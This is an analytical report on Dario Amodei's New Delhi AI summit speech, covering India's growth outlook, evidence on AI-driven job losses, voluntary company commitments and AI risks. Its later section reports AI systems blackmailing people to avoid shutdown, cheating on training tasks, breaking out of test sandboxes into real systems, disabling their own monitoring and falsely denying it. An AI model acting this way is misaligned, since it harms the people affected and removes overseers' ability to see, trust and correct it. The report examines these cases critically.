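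On December 4, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, raised its growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in March 2027 from 7.1 to 7.5 percent. It expects 7.2 and 7.3 percent in the two quarters after that, according to IANS's *RBI raises GDP growth forecast to 7.5 pc for FY27* (2026). The bank also raised its main interest rate that day by half a point to 6 percent, and listed strong economic activity among the things that could raise inflation. It evidently thinks India is already growing about as fast as its workers, factories and harvests allow. AI would have to raise that limit for growth to speed up, because extra demand alone would only raise prices.

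Farming is the largest obstacle. Farming and mining together grew by only 1.2 percent in the latest quarter. They make up roughly a fifth of output, so if they continued at that rate, the rest of the economy would have to grow by about 31 percent for total growth to reach 25 percent. Finance, real estate, IT and professional services, which together contributed most to the service sector's growth, grew by 11.8 percent.

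The usual remedy is for farmers to move to better jobs. According to Finger and Suphaphiphat, an extra worker in services produces more than four times as much as one with the same education in farming. If 40 percent of workers farm and produce one unit each, and the other 60 percent produce four each, moving every farmer to the better jobs would raise total output by 43 percent. That is less than two years of growth at 25 percent, and some people would still have to grow food. Small firms could also become more productive. The smallest Indian enterprises produce less than 20 percent as much per worker as large ones, compared with nearly 45 percent in the United States. Finger and Suphaphiphat blame complex rules that discourage firms from growing, and those rules would remain even if AI helped shopkeepers fill in the forms.

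Electricity generation would also have to grow very fast. India generates about 2,000 terawatt-hours a year. If generation grew 25 percent a year along with the economy, it would reach about 18,600 terawatt-hours in ten years, nearly twice what China generates now. At half that rate, it would still more than triple.

Software may be a more promising source of growth because it doesn't depend on harvests and needs little power. India's exports of software and business services are worth about $225 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of GDP. If AI doubled them in a single year, it would add about 6 percentage points to that year's growth only. To raise India's growth from 7.5 to 25 percent on their own, these exports would have to quadruple in the first year. AI could also shrink them, because clients may need fewer people to write their code.

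The IMF's estimates are far below Amodei's figure. Kristalina Georgieva, its head, told the summit on the same day that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth, according to the IMF's *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026). The Hans India's *AI can spur global growth, help India achieve VB goal* (2026) quotes her as saying, "This is the magnitude that we see for India". To raise India's growth from 7.5 percent to 20 or 25 percent, AI would have to add 16 to 22 times that amount.

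Even 0.8 points is high compared with the IMF's own research. Finger and Suphaphiphat report staff simulations in which AI raises productivity in emerging Asia, including India, by 0.3 to 3 percentage points over a decade, or at most 0.3 a year. If capital keeps pace, as in the growth formula, that adds at most about half a point to annual growth. The simulations are based on each economy's exposure to AI and readiness for it, so they describe the gradual spread of a useful tool and leave out machines that replace all labor.

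Georgieva said the extra 0.8 points would put India's goal of becoming a developed country within reach. The government's target date is 2047, and a speaker at the Carnegie Endowment said this would require an income of $15,000 to $18,000 per person. If the economy grew by 8.3 percent a year and the population by 0.7 percent, income per person would rise from $2,800 to about $13,000 by then, at today's prices and exchange rates. Reaching $15,000 to $18,000 would take growth of 9 to 10 percent a year for two decades. Nilekani's 10 percent would be enough, but India has never sustained that rate for even a few years.

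## Job losses and the policies proposed in New Delhi

AI had not caused large-scale job losses by late 2026, but employers in the United States and France were hiring fewer young people for the kinds of work AI does best. Amodei expects far larger losses within a few years. The policies he proposed in New Delhi would help governments measure those losses but would do little to prevent them or to support the people affected.

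Amodei told the summit that AI would "greatly grow the economic pie", but so fast that disruption might follow. In the fireside conversation, according to Digital Watch, he called economic displacement a concern "of particular relevance to India". Workers can lose income even when the economy grows. If an economy grows by 20 percent while workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, their total income falls by 10 percent.

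### Why AI might differ from earlier machines

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10 or 20 percent. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the figure for entry-level jobs and agreed with his critics that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

Amodei used farming to explain how workers adapted to machines in the past. About 250 years ago, 90 percent of Americans lived on farms. Machines first took over parts of the work, which made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Even when machines did 90 percent of a job, people could do ten times as much of the remaining tenth. Once machines did nearly all the work, farm employment collapsed, but people found work in factories and later in offices.

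Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same path. One reason is that people need time to retrain, while AI's abilities change every few months. He concedes that this speed alone only makes the transition more painful, because workers could still recover eventually.

His argument about the breadth of AI's abilities is stronger. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar skills, so if a machine replaced only junior lawyers, they could try the other two fields. AI may disrupt all three at once. It may also be good at whatever new jobs the economy creates, whereas threshing machines couldn't do the factory jobs that farmhands moved into.

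He also expects AI to advance from lower to higher levels of ability, as it did in programming, where Anthropic's models went from mediocre to very strong. It would then displace people according to their intellectual ability, which is harder to change than their profession. He worries that the people displaced could form an "underclass" with very low wages or no work.

Finally, earlier machines left gaps for people to fill, such as loading the raw material. AI companies look for each gap and train the next model to close it, often within months. Amodei's example is image generators, which used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers. But models still don't retain what they learn from one task to the next, which is one of the main reasons employers continue to need people.

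### New work and comparative advantage

Many economists think that warnings like Amodei's rest on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) writes that AI can replace workers but can also raise productivity and so increase the demand for labor. The Treasury considers the net effect uncertain.

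The historical record supports optimism about jobs. The economist David Autor and his colleagues found that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. Amodei accepts this history but argues that AI's abilities are so broad that it could do the new jobs too.

Another argument, from comparative advantage, applies even if AI is better than people at everything. It says that people should specialize in the work at which they are least inferior. The numbers in this example are invented:

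| | Reports written per hour | Letters answered per hour | Letters given up to write one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on one chip | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The AI is 100 times as fast as the person at reports but only 50 times as fast at letters. If the person spends an hour answering 20 letters, the AI saves 72 seconds, enough to write two reports. The person could have written only one report in that hour, so there is still useful work for the person to do, because total output is higher when the person answers letters and the AI writes reports.

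However, the argument doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If the chip costs $3 an hour to rent, 72 seconds of its time cost 6 cents, so no employer would pay the person more than 6 cents an hour. Amodei makes the same objection, writing that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, wages may be very low, and even tiny costs of dealing with a person could outweigh the benefit.

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that wages could stay high because computing power is scarce. If AI has so much valuable work to do that companies bid the chip's rent up to $1,000 an hour, the person's hour of writing letters is worth $20. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the supply of computing power will keep up with demand. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, which supports Amodei's view for any task AI can already do well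 by itself. For tasks it can't do, cheaper AI may raise wages by helping people get more done.

### American payroll records

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, a company that processes payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow the same firms, which had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

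Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed jobs 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. Older workers had no comparable gap.

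The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from firing more of them. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure. If it kept widening by four points every eleven months, it would reach 50 percent in about 2033, three years after Amodei's deadline. This projection is a poor test of his forecast because it assumes a steady rate, while his forecast depends on acceleration. The gap also measures a shortfall relative to other jobs, which is not quite the same as the share of jobs that AI eliminates.

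Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic Economic Index, published by Amodei's company, which separates tasks people hand over completely to Claude from tasks they work on with it. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users tend to hand over the task. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where users tend to work with Claude, especially for experienced workers.

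This only partly fits Amodei's account. The people losing out are beginners, as he forecast, but they lack experience rather than intellectual ability. They could gain that experience if someone hired them, so their prospects are better than those of his "underclass" would be. But firms that stop hiring beginners today may find few experienced workers in ten years.

The payroll records can't show how much of the gap AI caused. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, gives evidence for and against AI as a cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations or account for remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show smaller gaps. Large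 firms are also overrepresented in the ADP sample.

Their results also varied more with the method of analysis when they accounted for changes in each firm's overall hiring. This matters because a company that is cutting back for other reasons may stop hiring beginners first. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody yet knows whether it explains most of it.

### France and Canada

French data show a similar decline in hiring but no clear fall in the number of jobs. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compared occupations by how easily AI could perform or assist with their tasks. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen further in occupations more exposed to AI. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers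 exposés* (2026). The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for young people.

But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms. Hiring can fall without any job losses. Suppose a company with 100 employees normally replaces the 15 who leave each year. If only ten leave, it hires ten, so its hiring falls by a third while it still has 100 employees. That makes it harder for graduates to find a first job, but AI isn't necessarily the cause, since people also stay in their jobs when the economy is uncertain.

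The comparison between firms has a different weakness, because firms choose whether to adopt AI and growing firms may be more likely to do so. Their growth could hide jobs that AI has replaced. Genre and Parpais report that French firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, based on a survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026.

Canadian data don't show a general loss of jobs either. In a January 2026 study for Statistics Canada, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette found that employment had generally grown since November 2022, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that weren't. They couldn't separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States. However, the Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from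 highly exposed occupations are finding it increasingly hard to get work.

Moder and Pommer (2026), economists at the European Central Bank, reached a similar conclusion about the United States in *AI and the US labour market*. They found that AI's effect on total employment appeared muted, with growing evidence of harm to particular groups. So far, the data support Amodei's concern about entry-level work but not yet the scale of his forecast. The data also come from a period when AI could do much less than it can now, and hiring usually responds to new technology with a delay.

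### India's software companies

India's IT industry is worth about $300 billion a year, according to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit India pushes for a global AI commons*. Nasscom, the industry's trade association, put the sector's workforce at 5.8 million in 2025. That is only about 1 percent of India's workers, but the industry offers graduates some of their best opportunities. Much of its work is writing, testing and maintaining software for foreign clients, which is close to what AI does best.

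Many contracts charge clients by the number of people or hours. If AI lets each programmer do twice as much, a client needs half as many programmers for the same work. Employment holds steady only if clients order twice as much software once it costs half as much. Demand for software has often grown like this when programming became easier, but clients could also use AI to do more of the work themselves.

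Hiring at the large companies doesn't yet show a clear pattern. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the biggest of them, said in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2 percent of its staff. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI's productivity gains were the reason. TCS's workforce shrank by nearly 20,000 between July and September, while Infosys added about 8,000 people.

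Investors were more worried. On February 4, 2026, two weeks before Amodei's speech, an index of Indian IT shares fell by about 6 percent, its worst day in nearly six years. Anthropic had just released additions to Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to handle tasks such as reviewing contracts. Share prices reflect expected profits rather than jobs, so investors may only have expected clients to demand lower prices.

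The companies say big clients will need help to adopt AI, and Infosys's partnership with Anthropic is based on this idea. The slow adoption that Amodei described to Patel therefore brings them business. That business may not last, since AI can already do some of this work and Amodei expects it to close the remaining gaps. At the fireside conversation, he said he wanted existing Indian companies, large and small, to prosper along with Anthropic, but he didn't explain how they would keep their staff employed.

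The Indian government emphasizes the opportunities. Its Press Information Bureau expects AI to reshape the workforce in technology services and potentially create millions of jobs there within a few years. In October 2025 the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, estimated that AI could create up to 4 million jobs in five years, but warned that without a deliberate effort, employment in technology and customer services could fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031.

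Nilekani, whose company employs more than 300,000 people, warned that people would turn against AI if it only produced deepfakes and raised electricity bills. He blamed the resentment of blue-collar workers for the "train wreck of globalization" and predicted that white-collar resentment would do the same to AI. In a French survey that DG Trésor cites, 62 percent of people thought AI put jobs at risk.

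His answer was to deliver useful applications quickly, above all in farming, health and education. That might win AI many supporters in the villages, but it wouldn't help a programmer in Bengaluru who had lost her job. Globalization similarly brought cheap goods to nearly everyone, but that didn't win over the factory workers who lost their jobs because of it.

### What Amodei offered the Indian government

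In the keynote, Amodei offered to share data from the Anthropic Economic Index with Indian officials and to bring together economists, labor leaders and policymakers. The index breaks down Claude use by industry, task and location. The first releases covered only people who used Claude directly, but those since September 2025 also cover businesses that build it into their software.

Such data can give an early warning, because people start handing a task to AI before employment statistics change. But they show only what Claude's users do, not what happens to anyone's job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could use the index to study employment because they also had millions of payroll records with ages and job titles. India would need similar records, but most of its workers have no formal employment contract.

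Amodei's January essay contains a much longer list of remedies. He wants AI companies to encourage customers to do more with the same staff instead of doing the same work with fewer people. He suggests that employers find new roles for people whose work AI takes over, and that rich companies might eventually keep paying people who no longer produce anything of economic value. He also thinks wealthy individuals are obliged to help. But he concludes that a problem this large will need government intervention, mainly progressive taxes, perhaps including a tax on AI companies. He regards all these measures as a way to "buy time".

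Amodei didn't mention taxes at the summit, though taxing AI profits would be especially difficult for India. If an American company's AI replaces Indian workers, much of the profit goes to the United States, where India can't easily tax it. India used to tax some of the revenue of foreign digital companies directly, but it abolished the last of these levies in April 2025, while negotiating with Washington over trade. Taxation, Amodei's main remedy, therefore works best for the countries where the AI companies are based.

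### The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments were the summit's only agreement with AI companies that concerned jobs, and they also covered data. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced them on the morning of Amodei's speech and called the companies' representatives onto the stage. According to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he described the commitments as voluntary.

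Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make 'New Delhi AI Impact Pledge'* gives the fullest account of the two commitments:

1. Companies will improve the analysis of how people use AI for economic purposes. By the next summit they will publish statistics based on anonymized and aggregated usage data, either themselves or through an international project.
2. Companies will test how well their AI works in a selection of languages and cultural contexts, and will work with local organizations on tests for languages that lack them.

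The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* (2026) lists eleven signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* leaves out Amazon and Cohere. The longer list is probably right, because Vaishnaw called twelve people to the stage. Neither list includes a Chinese company.

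The wording lets companies choose the languages, the tests and which of their AI systems to evaluate. They don't have to publish any particular statistic or use a common format, so their figures may not be comparable. A company that does nothing would face embarrassment at most. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary reporting scheme that grew out of the G7.

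The commitments also do not require any support for workers, such as retraining, advance notice of layoffs or money for people who lose their jobs. Their value for employment policy depends on what governments do with the statistics.

The first commitment is easy for Anthropic to meet, since it had been publishing its index for a year before the summit. It released another edition in April 2026, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used in some of their tests. That edition meets the commitment but is little evidence that the agreement changed what the company does. OpenAI and Microsoft had also published figures on AI use before the summit. Publication by the other companies would be stronger evidence that the agreement had an effect, and they have until the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

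A single publication between summits would also be too slow to track the disruption Amodei describes. He complained in January that governments lack detailed, frequent data on AI adoption. The best models can now complete far longer tasks than they could when he spoke. Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main employment figures every month. Monthly usage data from all the signatories in a common format would be much more useful than an annual report from each.

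Nolan described the summit as producing a lot of investment and few binding commitments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told her it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Companies had promised more at the 2024 Seoul summit, at least on paper. Sixteen of them, including one from China, made voluntary safety commitments there, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits set in advance.

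The New Delhi summit was never likely to produce binding rules. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected centralized international oversight of AI in his speech, and most of the leading signatories are American. India also had little reason to press the signatories while it was courting their investment. By the end of the week, Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and other advanced technology over two years.

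## Autonomous behavior and misuse of AI models

Amodei mentions autonomous behavior and misuse in only part of one sentence in Digital Watch's transcript of the keynote, but his January essay explains his concern. Since the speech, models from several companies have broken into real computer systems during tests, and thieves have exploited AI in one of the largest robberies on record. These events support his fears about hacking and his claim that training produces behavior nobody intended. They provide little evidence for or against his worst fears: an AI that turns on humanity, an engineered plague, and a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow.

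### The security adviser's problem

Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a competent national security adviser would call the sudden appearance of the 50 million geniuses he imagines perhaps the most serious threat in a century. He lists five concerns, four of which he mentioned in the keynote.

| Category in the essay | What the adviser should ask | Keynote |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Is the new country hostile, and could it dominate the world? | "Autonomous behavior" |
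| Misuse for destruction | Could terrorists hire some of the geniuses? | Misuse by "individuals" |
| Misuse for seizing power | Could a dictator or a company that controls the country use it to dominate everyone else? | Misuse by "governments" |
| Economic disruption | Could it cause mass unemployment even if it is peaceful? | "Economic displacement" |
| Indirect effects | Could very rapid change destabilize society? | Not mentioned |

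Amodei links destruction with individuals because, if an attack is much easier than the defense against it, even weak people can do enormous damage, and there are a great many of them. He links seizing power with governments because an actor has to overcome everyone else to do it, which makes the strongest actors the most dangerous.

The keynote's wording leaves out AI companies, which could also seize power. Amodei ranks them fourth in the essay, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centers. He admits that this is awkward to write as the head of an AI company.

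Fortune pointed out that he had been warning about AI-assisted weapons, loss of control and job losses for years.

### Why a model might do something nobody asked for

Amodei's view of autonomy lies between two positions that he rejects. One, which he believes Yann LeCun holds, is that a model will do only what people train it to do, just as a robot vacuum cleaner never decides to murder its owner. Amodei answers that AI companies have already seen models deceive, blackmail, flatter and cheat, though nobody wanted them to. He compares training a model to growing something rather than building it.

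The other position is that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. Its proponents argue that developers train a model to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app or designing a drug, and that gaining power helps with almost any goal. They conclude that the model will learn to seek power in general and eventually do so in the real world, at humanity's expense.

Amodei calls this a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for proof. In his experience, it is very hard to predict from first principles what a model will learn from millions of training tasks. He also thinks the argument has a hidden assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's research suggests to him that models instead learn a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among these.

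Amodei's own argument needs fewer assumptions. Training produces strange behavior for many different reasons. Some of that behavior will be focused and persistent, increasingly so as developers build models that can stay on course through long tasks. Some of the persistent behavior will be destructive, and more capable models can do more damage. He suggests, for example, that a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat all the other players.

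He therefore considers disaster likely enough to justify a serious effort to prevent it, though not inevitable or even probable from first principles. This position is reasonable but hard to test, because he writes of a "measurable probability" without giving one in the essay, and almost any odd behavior in a model fits his account.

His best evidence in January came from Anthropic's own experiments:

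- When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, it deceived and undermined the company's employees.
- When they told it that it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. Models from the other major developers often did the same.
- When they told it not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible, it cheated, appeared to conclude that it was a bad person, and began to behave badly in other ways. Telling it that cheating was welcome, because it would reveal flaws in the tasks, solved the problem.

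### Objections to his middle position

Skeptics say such experiments trap the model by inventing situations in which bad behavior is the logical choice. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training tasks. That is a fair answer for the cheating experiment, but it doesn't show how often anything like the blackmail scenario would arise in normal use.

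Another objection is that well-behaved AI systems could keep a bad one in check. Amodei doubts this because companies use similar training methods, so their models may fail in similar ways, and because attackers sometimes have the advantage even when outnumbered.

People who are more worried than Amodei object to how he treats them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Amodei is trying to be helpful but also narrows the range of acceptable policies and dismisses anyone who speaks too plainly. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong calls the idea that AI would pursue goals single-mindedly "a carefully argued conclusion", not a hidden assumption.

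That conclusion rests partly on how training is changing. A model learns its humanlike characters by imitating human text. If developers rely more and more on rewarding results, whatever gets results should gradually replace those characters, and a system that is extremely good at getting results may have little humanity left. Amodei's observations come from today's models, so they can't rule this out. But the argument is a prediction from first principles about an AI that doesn't exist yet, and such predictions have a poor record.

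Amodei doesn't consistently distrust arguments from general incentives. In the same essay, he uses one to conclude that authoritarian countries would never agree to stop developing AI. He may well be right, but his argument is no better tested than the theory of power-seeking.

### Break-ins during tests

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

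Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behavior misaligned, meaning it went against what the company intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The assessment did not cover a separate incident that British government testers had reported.

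These incidents are a mild version of Amodei's video game example, because the models treated the real world as an exercise. People share the blame, since they had given the models false information. A human security tester might also have believed it at first, but a careful one would have stopped when the evidence contradicted it.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reported that Google had confirmed that Gemini entered three companies' systems. This fits Amodei's point that models from different developers may fail in similar ways. It may also mean that the developers made similar mistakes in setting up their tests.

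OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The 19 cases don't measure how common such behavior is, because OpenAI's agents carry out an enormous number of tasks and the company can publish only the cases it notices.

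The most worrying examples came on October 20. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), two agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems OpenAI uses to monitor them. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent removes obstacles to finishing a task, but it had no satisfying explanation.

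None of the published cases shows a model with a lasting plan of its own. The agents were mostly doing what someone had asked, but by means nobody had approved. These cases support Amodei's view that training is unpredictable, and are strong evidence against the idea that models do only what people want. They don't settle whether more capable models will develop hostile goals. An agent that disables its monitoring just to finish a task is still dangerous, because nobody can see what it does next.

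### The latest assessment of Claude

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low. In one test, researchers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and checked whether the models would use passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, and Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious package, in 39 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

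That is a twelvefold improvement in a few months, on a test closely related to what had gone wrong. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. In a British government test, an early version considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

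Amodei had warned about this in January. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognized some of Anthropic's tests, and a test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state to make it believe nobody was evaluating it. A model that thinks it may be in a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but a good score is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test in nearly every run.

He also set a goal for 2026 of training Claude to "almost never" go against the spirit of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. He was optimistic because training a model's character, rather than giving it a list of rules, seemed to carry over well to new situations.

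Anthropic's later findings are mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) found that training older models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced their own misbehavior to about zero on a very different test. Training on documents about the constitution also helped. But in December Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's account and the summer's break-ins suggest that Anthropic hasn't reached Amodei's goal.

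### Individuals who want to destroy

Amodei argues that few people have both the ability and the wish to kill on a huge scale. Someone who could make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill many people but can't. Amodei fears that AI could guide the loner through making such a weapon over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer repair a computer.

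Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. How much this matters depends on how likely success was before and how many people try. If ten people each have a 1 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. If AI triples each person's chance to 3 percent, that combined chance rises to about 26 percent. AI might also lead more people to think an attempt is worthwhile.

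Amodei says the best objection is one he rarely hears: few violent people would choose to carry out a biological attack. Such an attack takes patience, may infect the attacker, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many killers have. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as many people became able to carry one out, but he considers it reckless to rely on killers preferring other methods.

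Anthropic's main defense is a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous biological content. It adds nearly 5 percent to the cost of running some models. No law requires such a program, so competitors can save money by leaving it out. Amodei also supports mandatory checks on companies that make DNA to order. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus.

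No known biological attack has involved AI, so events in 2026 neither confirmed nor refuted this part of the essay. AI has mostly helped attackers with computer crime, which Amodei considers less deadly and easier to defend against than biological attacks.

### Mythos Preview and computer crime

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company instead gave it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. According to headlines in Fortune's *Dario Amodei* archive, the White House chief of staff arranged to meet Amodei about the model, and a group of users leaked it within weeks. Limiting access can give defenders some time, but evidently doesn't guarantee it.

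Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Attackers can't use a flaw until someone works out how to exploit it, so if AI speeds up that step more than it speeds up discovery and repair, defenders have less time to fix the flaws they already know about.

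Seven months is a short lead. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic had reported misuse of its own models before the summit. In August 2025 it said a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, and to demand ransoms. That November it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, but Claude had also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them.

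In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). As part of the operation, they hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

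If Segal is right, the Binance theft is a poor example of AI making an attacker more capable, as Amodei describes, because the danger came from a company giving an AI tool access to valuable systems. The spying campaign is a better example, though the group behind it was already skilled. Neither case involved the essay's most dangerous figure, an unskilled person who gains an expert's abilities.

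### Governments and companies that want power

Amodei probably worries more about the use of AI to seize power than about lone attackers. He describes four tools a government could use: swarms of autonomous armed drones, surveillance that reads everyone's communications, propaganda tailored to each person, and an AI strategist. Today's dictators depend on soldiers, police officers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Machines that did those jobs would remove that limit on their power.

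Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". In his view, this rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He considers autonomous weapons a harder case because they also have legitimate uses, as in the defense of Ukraine, so he asks for great caution and for rules that prevent a few people from controlling them.

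This became a practical question a week after the keynote, when Amodei publicly refused to drop two restrictions on the use of Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of War wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for either use, and then labeled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. The dispute doesn't show that the department intended any abuse. But "lawful" may be a weak limit, since Amodei had argued in January that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation held in public. Until now the government couldn't have done much with the recordings because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could.

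The evidence on propaganda is mixed. AI is already more persuasive than expert humans in open conversation, but Amodei fears an AI that knows a person for years and quietly shapes their opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Among 3,160 people, eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The study was much shorter than the years Amodei describes and tested views on one policy rather than an ideology, but its result does not support the idea that hidden influence is especially powerful.

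Quartz also read the essay as a positioning statement, in which Amodei presents Anthropic as the only company voicing concern about AI while it races to build it. But his proposals would apply to Anthropic too. He wants outsiders to watch AI companies closely, and suggests that the companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

### Where the 10 to 25 percent came from

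The OECD's AI-written summary of Amodei's appearance in New Delhi includes a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophic harm, but that figure appears in neither the keynote nor the fireside conversation.

The range is genuine but predates the summit by more than two years. Amodei gave it in October 2023 on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* as his estimate of the chance that something would go catastrophically wrong for human civilization, counting both misbehavior by AI and misuse by people. Fortune (2023) reported that he had told an interviewer that July there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%". In Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. The summary probably took the range from a news article that mentioned it as background. It also added the condition "if not properly regulated", which is in neither the Fortune nor the Axios report.

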